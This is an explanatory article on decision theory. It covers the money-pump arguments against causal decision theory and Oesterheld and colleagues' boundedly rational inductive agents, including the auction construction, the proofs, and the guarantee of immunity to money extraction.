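The buyer in the Adversarial Offer loses only on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. Paying is a sure loss of 20 cents, because the buyer could refuse both the cancellation and the boxes and lose nothing.

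A causal reasoner pays on Monday. It treats its Tuesday choice as an event to predict, and it predicts that it will buy a box that is probably empty. It therefore expects to lose 25 cents if it does not pay, so it prefers to pay 20 cents. As in the Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays to prevent its own later choice. The fault seems to lie in Tuesday's reasoning, because any agent that expected to reason causally on Tuesday would have reason to pay on Monday, whatever decision theory it used before Tuesday.

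*Dutch-Booking CDT*, by Abram Demski, exploits a change in the agent's expectations at the moment of choice. In its example, Death in Damascus, Death has predicted where a traveller will be, and the traveller must choose between staying and fleeing. While choosing, a traveller who reasons causally gives itself a 50% chance of survival, so it pays 1 unit for a side bet that returns 3 if it survives. Once it has acted, it expects to die, so it accepts half a unit in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The two payments of 3 cancel, and the traveller has lost half a unit whether it lives or dies.

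Causal theorists can reply that rationality applies to one choice at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that an agent directly controls only its present choice, so a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational. On that view, a sure loss over two days does not prove that either day's choice was wrong.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has challenged this reply. The simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem relies on the principle that an agent should not choose an act if it knows that some identifiable alternative would leave it better off. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* reports Ahmed's argument that whatever supports this principle also supports a matching principle for sequences of acts. Even if the reply succeeds, it does not help with the original Adversarial Offer, which involves only one choice.

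A causal reasoner's plans can also change over time in Newcomb's problem. It would pay to bind itself to taking one box before the predictor studies it, but afterwards it takes two. Defenders of causal reasoning can explain the change, because a commitment can affect the prediction only if it comes first. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no prediction is made between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made hers on Sunday.

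They also consider a modified theory, policy-CDT, under which the buyer follows on Tuesday the plan it would have committed to on Monday. This buyer does not pay the 20 cents, because a plan to refuse everything is certain to do better. But it still buys a box in the original offer, where there is no earlier choice. The theory's implications are also unclear if the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision with money from their joint account.

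In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes the premise that a causal reasoner would buy a box. He holds that an option must maximise expected utility by the agent's probabilities at the time of choice, not by those it held before deliberating. Neither buying a box nor refusing meets that condition, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the predictor cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. It even does better than an evidential reasoner, who buys nothing.

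If the predictor can foresee the buyer's final choice, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks refusing is still intuitively better than buying, but could understand someone who says that rationality has no answer here. Either way, Schwarz does not think causal decision theory permits the choices that lead to the sure loss. Paying 20 cents would be a reasonable precaution for someone who expects to do something stupid on Tuesday. Schwarz's reply is a good defence against the charge that the theory recommends a loss. But a predictable buyer still needs a further rule for refusing, which the stability requirement does not provide.

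Schwarz finds a case by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle (A for B, B for C, C for A). A predictor has put $0 in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a debt of $100 in the one before. Suppose the agent has taken A:

- If it intends to keep A, then A probably contains $0 and B $100. Swapping looks $40 better after the fee.
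- If it intends to swap, then A probably contains the debt and B contains $0. Swapping again looks $40 better.

The causal reasoner therefore swaps and probably ends up $60 down, while an agent that keeps its first box breaks even. Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has put the debt in the first box of an agent she expects to swap, who therefore starts out worse off. That may justify the swap itself. But over 100 games against a predictor who is never wrong, the causal reasoner finishes $6,000 behind the other agent.

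### A game the player never leaves

Stuart Armstrong devised a game in which, each round, the player says "zero", says "one" or leaves. A predictor guesses what the player will say, and the player's choice has no influence on the guess. If the guess is right, the player loses 1 and plays another round. If it is wrong, the player wins 3 and the game ends. Leaving costs nothing. If the predictor is never wrong, an evidential reasoner would notice this after a few rounds and leave.

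A causal reasoner stays. Let *p* be its probability that the predictor has guessed "zero". The expected gains from the next round are

"one": 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1

"zero": 3(1 − *p*) − *p* = 3 − 4*p*

These add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more, whatever *p* is. Leaving is worth 0, so the player always prefers another round.

Past losses can change *p*, but no value of *p* makes leaving look better. Suppose the player has lost 50 rounds by saying "one" and now thinks there is a 90% chance that the next guess is "one". Then *p* is 0.1 and "zero" looks worth 2.6, so the player says "zero", which the predictor has also foreseen. After many such switches, the player may decide that it has no idea what the next guess will be. Then *p* is 0.5 and both answers look worth 1, the least the better answer can look worth. The player may even believe that the predictor will be right again,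 after a thousand correct guesses. But that belief is about how guesses match choices, so it doesn't affect the causal calculation, which uses the same *p* for every choice.

This calculation considers one round at a time. A player that looks further ahead might expect to keep losing and leave now to prevent it, much as the buyer pays on Monday. This doesn't work if a seller makes the Adversarial Offer every day regardless of what the buyer did the day before. A causal reasoner then loses an average of 25 cents a day, or $250 over 1,000 days, and its average earnings never approach what it would have earned by refusing.

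Suppose the buyer sees what is in both boxes each evening. Over 400 days it buys each box 200 times, and whenever the seller's prediction is wrong, she has predicted that it would buy the other box.

| | Days | Box 1 full | Box 2 full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer took box 1 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Buyer took box 2 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| All days | 400 | 200 | 200 |

Over all 400 days, each box was full half the time and held $1.50 on average, which makes $1 look like a good price. The causal reasoner relies on these totals because it knows its choice does not affect what is in the boxes. In the separate rows, the box the buyer took was full on only a quarter of the days, so it held 75 cents on average.

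### Could the buyer revise its causal model?

The buyer would stop buying if it concluded from this pattern that buying a box makes it likely to be empty. But it has good reason to think that conclusion false, because it knows that the seller filled the boxes a day earlier.

A proper experiment would not help either. Suppose the buyer flips a coin to choose between the boxes on some days, and the seller can neither foresee the result nor tell that the buyer is using a coin. On those days the box it takes is full half the time, and the buyer correctly concludes that taking a box does not empty it. It can explain its results on the other days by a common cause, because its way of thinking determines its choice and also lets the seller predict that choice. Anyone measuring the effect of buying would therefore disregard the other days, even though those are when the buyer loses money.

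One can instead change how the theory represents causes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) says that neither causal nor evidential reasoners accurately capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* proposes a remedy for a related trap in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

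In the paper's scheme, an adversary tricks an agent that follows "temporal" causal decision theory into choosing worse options than it could have had. This theory treats causation as physical processes ordered in time. The paper proposes a "structural" version instead, which treats causation as constraints on the sources of variation in a system and adds an axiom about which way the arrows in a causal diagram should point. An agent that follows the structural version isn't tricked this way, and it also does better than the temporal agent in a series of standard decision problems.

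A learner can also stop losing without settling that question, given more data, if it judges each option by the results of taking it. In Armstrong's game, every "zero" and every "one" has cost the player 1, and leaving costs nothing, so a player that compares those results leaves. It doesn't need to know how the predictor works or whether its choices influence her.

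## A learning rule that tests what each strategy promises

In Armstrong's game, the player faces the same three choices every round and can keep a tally for each one. In most series of decisions, an offer may never return in the same form, and the learner then has to judge general strategies, such as always taking the largest sum available. Comparing two strategies by their average rewards can mislead the learner, because it may have tried each on different problems.

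Oesterheld and colleagues describe a learner that picks a number from a set and receives that number as its reward. One strategy always takes the largest number. A worse strategy takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. Suppose odd rounds offer 0.2 and 0.4, and even rounds offer 0.6 and 0.9. If the learner tries the better strategy only in odd rounds and the worse one only in even rounds, the better one averages 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. Choosing at random which strategy to try would remove this bias, but only if nothing in the learner's environment can predict the choice.

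The solution is to attach a promise to each strategy in each round, a number for the reward it will bring. A strategy with its promises is called a hypothesis. The better strategy can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds, and the learner will get the promised reward whenever it tests the strategy. A learner that keeps taking 0.6 in even rounds is ignoring a promise of 0.9 that no test has shown to be false. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, is a learner that does not ignore such promises or overestimate its own rewards on average.

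### What the standard theory cannot handle

Oesterheld and colleagues designed the criterion for agents that cannot compute everything and whose environment may predict their choices. Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, is hard to apply in both situations because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical and mathematical truth relevant to its choice.

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, the agent should work out the digit and take the bet if it is 1, but no realistic agent can do that. An agent that cannot guess the digit better than chance should take the certain 0.6, but a theory that treats the digit as already known cannot recommend this.

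Prediction causes a different problem. In a simplified version of the Adversarial Offer, a safe option pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the safe option, and pays 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent makes no random choices and knows everything that follows from its own program. If it knows it will take the safe option, it knows the risky one pays 1, so it takes the risky one. If it knows it will take the risky option, it knows that option pays 0, so it takes the safe one. Either way, it does something other than what it knew it would do, which is a contradiction.

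Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, explains why it is hard for an agent to avoid these puzzles by learning what each option would pay when it does not take some of the options. For example, suppose an agent chooses between $5 and $10 and gets its expectations from a betting market. A rich trader bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The agent believes the market and takes the $5. Because the agent did not take the $10, the bet is void, so the trader loses nothing and can make it again next time.

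Trying each option at random now and then can mislead the agent because, as Garrabrant points out, a random choice may be harder to predict than a deliberate one. Suppose the agent also gets a large prize whenever a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor cannot foresee the random trials, so in those trials the prize does not depend on what the agent takes, and the $10 looks better by $5. The agent settles on the $10 and misses the prize. A BRIA learns about a hypothesis by doing what the hypothesis recommends, using only the rewards it has received, and does not need random trials.

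### The criterion

In round *t*, the agent makes a choice *c*ₜ and gives an estimate *e*ₜ, between 0 and 1, of the reward it will get. It then receives the reward *r*ₜ. A hypothesis likewise recommends one of the options and makes a promise *p*ₜ, a number between 0 and 1.

The criterion is always relative to a set of hypotheses that the agent is willing to consider, such as every program of up to 8 megabytes or every strategy that a computer can work out within a given time.

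The first requirement concerns the agent's own estimates. Its cumulative overestimation after *T* rounds is

overestimation(*T*) = Σ (*e*ₜ − *r*ₜ), summed over rounds 1 to *T*

The agent does not overestimate on average in the limit if, for every ε > 0, overestimation(*T*)/*T* eventually stays at or below ε. It may underestimate by any amount.

The other requirement concerns the hypotheses, and it takes four definitions:

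- A hypothesis outpromises the agent in round *t* if *p*ₜ > *e*ₜ. Oesterheld and colleagues also say that the agent rejects the hypothesis in that round.
- A test set *M* for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended.
- The empirical record of the hypothesis compares what it delivered in those tests with what it promised:

  record(*T*) = Σ (*r*ₜ − *p*ₜ), summed over the rounds in *M* up to round *T*

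- The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely many times, or if the record, read off in the rounds where the agent rejects it, falls towards minus infinity.

A BRIA is an agent that does not overestimate and that covers every hypothesis in the set.

If the agent tests a hypothesis three times, with promises of 0.9 and rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the hypothesis has a record of −0.9 + 0.1 − 0.9 = −1.7. That is enough to reject it for a while. To keep rejecting it, the agent must keep testing it and the shortfall must grow without bound, so a run of bad luck cannot rule out a hypothesis permanently.

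The agent doesn't have to test every hypothesis. If the options pay 1/3 and 2/3, a hypothesis that recommends the lower-paying option and promises 1/3 gives bad advice, but its promise is accurate. Once the agent's own estimate stays at 1/3 or above, the hypothesis never promises more than that estimate, so the agent can ignore it.

### Betting on distant digits of π

A repeated version of the π bet shows why a BRIA has to meet both requirements. In round *t*, the agent chooses between a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π and a guaranteed reward *x*ₜ, which changes from round to round. The digits soon become impractical to compute. The University of Tsukuba (2016) reported a run of more than 320 hours that reached the 10¹⁷-th hexadecimal digit, which lies near binary digit 2⁵⁸·⁵. By round 59, the bet is on a later digit than that.

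As far as anyone can tell, an agent that cannot compute these digits can do no better than treat them as coin tosses, although Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no proof. If it can do no better, the agent should learn to take the bet when *x*ₜ is below 0.5 and the certain reward when *x*ₜ is above 0.5.

Avoiding overestimation does not produce this behaviour, because it does not restrict the agent's choices. An agent could always take the bet and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, which are right on average.

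Covering the hypotheses is also not enough without the limit on estimates. If an agent estimates 1 in every round, no hypothesis can promise more than it estimates, because promises never exceed 1. The agent therefore covers every hypothesis without testing any, no matter how badly it chooses.

Suppose a hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and promises exactly *x*ₜ. It keeps its promise in every test, so its record stays at 0. Because the record never falls towards minus infinity, a BRIA can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times, so from some round on *e*ₜ is at least *x*ₜ. Since a BRIA does not overestimate, its rewards must on average be at least as high as those estimates. But an agent could achieve this by always taking the certain reward, even when it is tiny.

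A second hypothesis corrects that. It always recommends the bet on π and promises slightly less than 0.5, such as 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the timing of its tests is unrelated to them, so the bet pays 0.5 on average in those tests and the hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely often too, and its estimates must eventually stay at 0.49 or above. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The promises must be slightly below 0.5 because the record of a hypothesis that promised exactly 0.5 would rise and fall at random, and the agent could keep rejecting it whenever the record fell very low.

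In the limit, the agent's estimate is at least the larger of *x*ₜ and 0.5, and the agent must earn that much on average. Suppose *x*ₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.8. Always taking the certain reward earns 0.55 on average, and always betting earns 0.5. The criterion requires (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65. An agent that cannot predict the digits can reach that average only by betting when *x*ₜ is 0.3 and declining when it is 0.8, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

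### Choosing by auction

The definitions describe a BRIA but don't show how to build one. Oesterheld and colleagues give a construction inspired by logical induction, a market method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It runs an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has an account of virtual money, called its wealth, which starts at 0.

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or its whole wealth if that is less.
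2. The highest bidder wins. The agent takes the option that the winner recommends and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.
4. Every hypothesis, whether it won or not, receives a small allowance.

A hypothesis that promises too much pays more than it gets back, so its wealth shrinks and it soon cannot afford to bid what it promises. Hypotheses that keep their promises at least break even.

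Oesterheld and colleagues suggest an allowance of 1/(*n* · *i*²) in round *n* for the hypothesis in place *i* on the list. We can test this on the simplified Adversarial Offer with two hypotheses. The first recommends the risky option and promises 0.9, but that option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so we call this hypothesis the false promiser. The second is honest. It recommends the safe option and promises 0.5. Both start with nothing, so they tie at 0 in the first auction, and we let the false promiser win.

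| Round | False promiser bids | Honest hypothesis bids | Winner | Reward | False promiser's wealth afterwards | Honest hypothesis's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | False | 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.250 | False | 0 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.375 | False | 0 | 0.333 | 0.458 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.458 | Honest | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.583 | 0.500 | False | 0 | 0.200 | 0.613 |
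| 6 | 0.200 | 0.500 | Honest | 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.654 |
| 7 | 0.367 | 0.500 | Honest | 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.690 |
| 8 | 0.510 | 0.500 | False | 0 | 0.125 | 0.721 |

In round 2, for example, the false promiser has 1.000 and bids its full promise of 0.9. It wins, receives nothing, and is left with 0.1. The round 2 allowance of 1/2 then brings its balance to 0.6.

This is a poor start. The false promiser wins five of the eight rounds, and the agent earns less than 0.19 on average when it could have had 0.5. But from round 5 on the honest hypothesis can always afford its full bid of 0.5, so the false promiser has to pay more than 0.5 for each further win. The wins in rounds 2 and 3 cost it 0.9 and 0.6. It never earns a reward, so its only income is its allowance, which over a million rounds adds up to

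1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 14.4

That buys at most 28 wins, since each costs more than 0.5. Including the opening tie, which cost nothing, the false promiser wins at most 29 of the first million rounds.

The false promiser wins exactly 28 times in a million rounds. After a win in round *n*, it has to save until about round 1.65*n* before it can win again, so its wins become rarer but never stop. If a reward of 0 means losing $1 and a reward of 0.5 means refusing, the agent loses $28 over the million rounds. The causal reasoner who faced the original Adversarial Offer every day lost an average of $250 in a thousand days.

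### Why the allowance never ends but always shrinks

Each hypothesis must receive an allowance that adds up to infinity over time, because a good hypothesis can start with bad luck. Suppose a hypothesis promises 0.6 for an option that pays 1 in 70% of rounds and 0 in the others. It starts with a wealth of 1, gets no allowance, and competes with the honest hypothesis that bids 0.5. If it fails its first test, which has a probability of 30%, it is left with 0.4, too little to outbid 0.5, and can never win again. The agent would permanently reject a strategy worth 0.7 a round because of one test in which it fell 0.6 short. An allowance with an infinite total guarantees that the hypothesis can always save up for another test.

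The allowance also has to shrink, because it funds the agent's mistakes. If the false promiser received 0.15 every round, its wealth after each win would rise from 0.15 to 0.30, 0.45 and then 0.60, and it would win every fourth round forever. The agent's average reward would stay near 0.375. The construction needs the total allowance for all hypotheses, averaged over the rounds so far, to go to zero. With an allowance of 1/(*n* · *i*²), the total for round *n* is at most about 1.645/*n*, even for an infinite list of hypotheses, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. But each hypothesis still receives an infinite total over all rounds, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

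These two properties are enough to prove that the auction produces a BRIA. Money enters the accounts only as allowances and rewards, and leaves only as winning bids. A hypothesis never pays more than it has, so the winning bids cannot exceed the rewards by more than the total allowance paid out. The winning bids are also the agent's estimates, so its cumulative overestimation cannot exceed that total either, and the average overestimation per round goes to zero. In the table, the eight winning bids add up to about 4.05 and the rewards to 1.5. The gap of 2.55 is the 3.40 paid out in allowances minus the 0.85 still in the two accounts.

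To show coverage, suppose a hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often. Each time it does, its wealth must be less than its promise, since otherwise it would have bid the full promise and the agent's estimate would be at least that high. So in each of those rounds it has less than 1 left, however much allowance it has received. It must have lost the rest in the auctions it won, which are its tests. As its total allowance grows without limit, so do its losses, and its record falls towards minus infinity. For example, the false promiser's record after a million rounds is 28 × (0 − 0.9) = −25.2.

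### What testing costs

The agent has to give up real rewards to run its tests. To test a hypothesis that recommends a disastrous choice, it has to make that choice. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld contrasts this with judging a forecaster, whose predictions one can check later even after ignoring them. Someone who ignores advice to exercise more will never find out whether the advice was good.

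As Oesterheld explains to Filan, how quickly the agent learns depends on how soon a good hypothesis gets money and on how much money goes to bad ones, and there is a trade-off between the two. Suppose a better hypothesis, which promises and delivers 0.6, is tenth in the list and so receives a hundredth of the first hypothesis's allowance. To outbid 0.5 it must first save more than 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds with an allowance of 1/(*n* · *i*²). With a more generous allowance of 1/(√*n* · *i*²), it needs fewer than 700 rounds. But the false promiser's income also grows, and in the auction with only two hypotheses it would win nearly 4,000 of the first million rounds instead of 28. Both schedules satisfy the definition of a BRIA, which doesn't limit how long learning can take.

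Auctions of this kind are older than the BRIA criterion. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces them to John Holland's "bucket brigade" and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine", in which simple programs bid for the right to act. In those systems, the winner pays its bid to the previous winner, so a program can earn money by creating a good situation for the next winner. In a BRIA's auction, the bid leaves the system because the agent's task is to do well in the current round.

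In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market of the older kind from language models with different instructions. The system sets each newcomer's bid just above its rivals' bids, so the newcomer wins the first auction it can enter. It deletes any participant whose wealth falls below zero. On a set of mathematics problems, the best run raised the accuracy of a group of small, restricted models from 15.9% to 57.0%. The same model working alone without restrictions scored 51.9%. Changing the rewards or raising the rent that participants pay cut the best result to between 44% and 47%, so the flow of money mattered there too. Unlike a BRIA, this system can lose a good strategy to early bad luck, because it replaces a bankrupt participant with an amended version and stops funding the original.

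### How much computing it takes

The agent can handle an infinite list of hypotheses with a finite amount of work in each round by bringing them in gradually. For example, in round *n* it can pay an allowance only to hypotheses listed before place *n*. The others have no money and cannot win, so the agent does not need to run them. For the earlier hypotheses, it only has to compute their promises, find the highest affordable bid and update the accounts.

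Oesterheld and colleagues prove that computing a BRIA takes barely more time than running the hypotheses it tests. Suppose a computer can list the hypotheses one after another, and each takes at most some constant multiple of *g*(*t*) time in round *t*. Then an auction can produce a BRIA in time proportional to *g*(*t*) · *q*(*t*), where *q* is any easily computed function that grows without limit, however slowly. If the hypotheses take time *t*², the agent might take *t*² · log log *t*. With natural logarithms, the extra factor is still below 3 at round one million. The factor has to grow because the agent runs more and more hypotheses, including slower ones.

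No cleverer design can remove that factor entirely if the agent is to be a BRIA for the set of all hypotheses that run within the time limit. The proof assumes that infinitely often the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1, and it works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent itself runs within the limit. Then some hypothesis within the limit can run a copy of the agent and find out what it is about to choose.
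2. Whenever there are at least two options and the agent's estimate is below 1, let this hypothesis recommend an option that the agent is not about to choose, and promise 1. In all other rounds, let it promise 0.
3. The hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often, so the agent must have tests that show its promises to be false. But a test means choosing what the hypothesis recommends, and in the rounds where it promises 1 the agent never does.
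4. Tests in the other rounds cannot lower its record, because no reward is less than 0. So the agent does not cover this hypothesis, and it is not a BRIA.

The same argument, under the same assumption, shows that no computable agent can be a BRIA for the set of all computable hypotheses. An auction avoids the contradiction because it runs slightly longer than any hypothesis it covers, so none of them can compute the agent's choice in time to recommend a different one.

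## Why this rule earns at least the guaranteed payoff

The auction shows that a computer can run a BRIA. The payoff results below follow from the BRIA criterion itself, so they hold for every BRIA, whether or not it uses an auction. The central result is Theorem 3 of Oesterheld and colleagues. If each round has an option with a guaranteed payoff, the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of those guaranteed payoffs.

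### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that in each round *t* one of the options, *a*ₜ, comes with a guaranteed minimum *L*ₜ, so that the agent's reward is at least *L*ₜ whenever it takes *a*ₜ. Suppose also that some hypothesis the agent considers can pick out *a*ₜ from the list of options and compute *L*ₜ within the time allowed. Then, in the limit,

(*r*₁ + … + *r*_T) / *T* ≥ (*L*₁ + … + *L*_T) / *T*

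The guarantees may fluctuate forever, so neither the average guarantee nor the average reward has to converge. But any shortfall of the average reward below the average guarantee must shrink to zero.

The proof uses one hypothesis, which always recommends *a*ₜ and promises exactly *L*ₜ.

1. A test of this hypothesis is a round in which the agent takes *a*ₜ. The reward is then at least *L*ₜ, so no test ever falls short of the promise, and the hypothesis's record never drops below 0.
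2. A BRIA can reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if its record falls towards minus infinity. This record does not, so the agent rejects the hypothesis in only a finite number of rounds. Call that number *K*.
3. In every other round, the agent's estimate *e*ₜ is at least *L*ₜ. In the *K* rejections it is lower, but by at most 1, because all these numbers lie between 0 and 1. The estimates up to round *T* therefore add up to at least *L*₁ + … + *L*_T − *K*.
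4. The rewards equal the estimates minus the cumulative overestimation, so

*r*₁ + … + *r*_T ≥ *L*₁ + … + *L*_T − *K* − overestimation(*T*)

5. Divide by *T*. Since *K* is fixed, *K*/*T* goes to zero. A BRIA does not overestimate on average in the limit, so overestimation(*T*)/*T* eventually stays below any positive margin. That leaves the inequality in the theorem.

The guarantee only has to hold in rounds where the agent takes the safe option. The theorem makes no assumption about why the option pays what it does or what it would have paid in the other rounds, and it doesn't require that hypothetical payoff to be defined.

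The theorem protects the buyer only if some hypothesis in the set can find the safe option in time. Suppose a seller presents two sealed forms in each round, one of which declines the sale, and the buyer can tell them apart only by factoring a number with thousands of digits. If no hypothesis can do that in time, the theorem gives no protection, even though a safe option is available in every round.

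The safe option can be something other than refusing. In the problem where the learner picks a number and receives it as a reward, taking the largest number is a safe option that guarantees a payoff of that number. With 0.2 and 0.4 on offer in odd rounds and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds, a BRIA must average at least (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65. No strategy can earn more, so the agent takes the largest number in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

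### Why this counts as immunity

Oesterheld and colleagues interpret the theorem as "an immunity to money extraction schemes". The victim of such a scheme could have kept its money by refusing. If refusing pays 0.5 in every round, it is a safe option with *L*ₜ = 0.5, so a BRIA's average loss per round must approach zero.

The proof needs no assumption about the seller. Even if she has a copy of the agent's program and changes the goods, the order of the offers and the wording every day, a hypothesis that recommends refusing every offer still applies.

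However, the average covers all rounds, so gains in some could offset losses in others. A learner that gains 20 cents in odd rounds and loses 20 cents in even ones averages 0.5, the same as refusing every time. The theorem rules this out too if a hypothesis can tell in advance which offers bring the gain. Taking those offers and refusing the rest guarantees 0.6 and 0.5 in alternate rounds, which raises the guaranteed average to 0.55. Gains that no hypothesis can foresee do not raise the guaranteed average, so they may offset losses indefinitely.

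In the Simplified Adversarial Offer from the previous section, the safe option pays ½ and the risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. If the agent takes the risky option in a share *f* of the first *T* rounds, its average reward is

½(1 − *f*)

By the theorem, this must be at least ½ in the limit, so *f* goes to zero. The agent ends up almost always taking the safe option. It doesn't need to randomise or work out what reward the risky option would have given. That reward would have been 1 in every round where the agent played safe, but the agent can't learn this from the rewards it receives.

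If a BRIA's set of hypotheses includes the false promiser, which recommends the risky option and promises 0.9, the BRIA will take that option infinitely often. The agent's average reward cannot exceed ½, so it cannot keep its estimates at 0.9 or above without overestimating. It therefore rejects the false promiser infinitely often, and the false promiser's record must fall towards minus infinity. Each test lowers the record by only 0.9, so there must be infinitely many tests. The total loss grows without limit for every such BRIA, while the loss per round goes to zero.

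Filan's interview with Oesterheld includes a similar case, in which the agent must name the highest price it would pay for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. It gives the same answer in almost all rounds, but occasionally it has to try each of the others, including the full dollar.

The causal reasoner from Oesterheld and Conitzer's original Adversarial Offer kept buying boxes because it treated their contents as fixed when calculating what to do. A BRIA makes no such calculation. If the seller stays 75% accurate and the reward is (2 + gain in dollars)/4, refusing gives a reward of 0.5 and buying a box gives 0.4375 on average. Buying in a fixed share of rounds would keep a BRIA's average reward below 0.5, contradicting the theorem, so it learns to refuse.

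The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor is never wrong. Taking only the opaque box then guarantees $1 million, while taking both boxes pays $1,000, so a BRIA that faces the problem repeatedly learns to take only the opaque box. Oesterheld and colleagues say that BRIAs generally agree with evidential decision theory in problems of this kind. The criterion does not include payoffs for options the agent did not take, so the causal theorist's point that the second box always adds $1,000 does not affect it.

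### Random payoffs and games

Many good offers have no guaranteed payoff in a single round. Suppose a bet gains $1 with probability 60% and otherwise loses $1. On the scale where refusing has a payoff of 0.5, the bet has a payoff of 1 or 0, with a mean of 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the payoffs are independent and a hypothesis can compute the mean, a BRIA earns at least 0.6 on average in the limit, with probability 1. An agent that refused every offer would therefore not be a BRIA, even though no seller could take money from it.

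The proof follows the earlier argument about the bet on π, using a hypothesis that promises slightly less than the mean, such as 0.59. By the law of large numbers, repeated tests improve the hypothesis's record, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it.

Payoffs that are fixed but hard to predict, such as those set by distant digits of π, work the same way if they are unpredictable enough. The agent's program decides when to test the bet, and if it could predict the digits, it might test only when the bet was about to lose. The theorem therefore requires that no method with as much computing time as the agent can pick out rounds in which the payoff averages more or less than its stated mean. A hypothesis may need much less computing time than the agent has to give that mean.

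A related result uses a stricter notion of randomness, under which no bettor with a feasible strategy can grow rich by betting on the payoffs at even odds. If a BRIA averaged less than ½ when such a sequence was available, its tests would include more zeros than ones, and a bettor could profit by staking a little on zero each time. For example, with 11 zeros for every 10 ones, a bettor who always staked 4% of their wealth would keep multiplying it by about 1.02 every 21 tests. This would contradict the sequence's randomness, so the BRIA must average at least ½.

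In a game against another player, the safe option is the action with the highest worst-case payoff. This is called the maximin payoff, and the agent can guarantee it by choosing that action. A hypothesis that always recommends this action and promises the maximin payoff never promises more than the action yields, so a BRIA earns at least that payoff in the limit, whatever the opponent does.

This guaranteed payoff can be very low. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the agent gets 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. Either action could lose, so the guaranteed payoff is 0, and an opponent who predicts the agent perfectly can keep it from getting more. If the agent can also choose by tossing a coin that the opponent can't predict, it gets ½ on average when it does so, and the result for random payoffs raises the guaranteed payoff to ½.

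The criterion allows almost any outcome above the guaranteed payoff. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play giving both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of BRIAs comes arbitrarily close to it. For example, suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 0.7 each if both cooperate and 0.3 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting guarantees 0.3, but two BRIAs could cooperate in 90% of rounds and always estimate 0.5. This is not an overestimate, because cooperation alone earns them 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 per round.

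The players use the remaining rounds for tests, in which one player tries an action and the other responds with whatever hurts that player most. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and predicts a payoff of 0.9, the agent tests it only when the opponent also defects. Each test yields 0.3, which is 0.6 less than predicted, and these shortfalls accumulate into the bad record that justifies rejecting the hypothesis. Defecting would have yielded the predicted payoff in the cooperative rounds, but the agent never tests the hypothesis there.

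That construction coordinates the two players' tests. Oesterheld tells Filan that exact copies would also learn to cooperate, since each defects whenever the other does. But in Oesterheld's experiments, which used relatively simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. Both outcomes yield at least the guaranteed payoff of 0.3.

### How long the guarantee can take

The proof subtracts two amounts from the sum of the guarantees: the overestimation and the number of rejections *K*. In the auction, the overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance. With the earlier schedule of 1/(*n* · *i*²), this means

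overestimation(*T*) ≤ (π²/6) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*T*)

After a million rounds, the sum in brackets is about 14.39 and the bound is about 24 units of reward. On the $1 scale, a unit is worth $2, so the bound is about $47 in total, or less than a hundredth of a cent per round.

That figure excludes losses made before the safe hypothesis has enough money to win an auction. Suppose the hypothesis in first place recommends a trade that always pays 0.2, a loss of 60 cents, and accurately promises 0.2. The safe hypothesis, in place *i*, recommends refusing and promises 0.5. No other hypothesis bids. In the first auction, the two tie at 0 and the first-place hypothesis wins.

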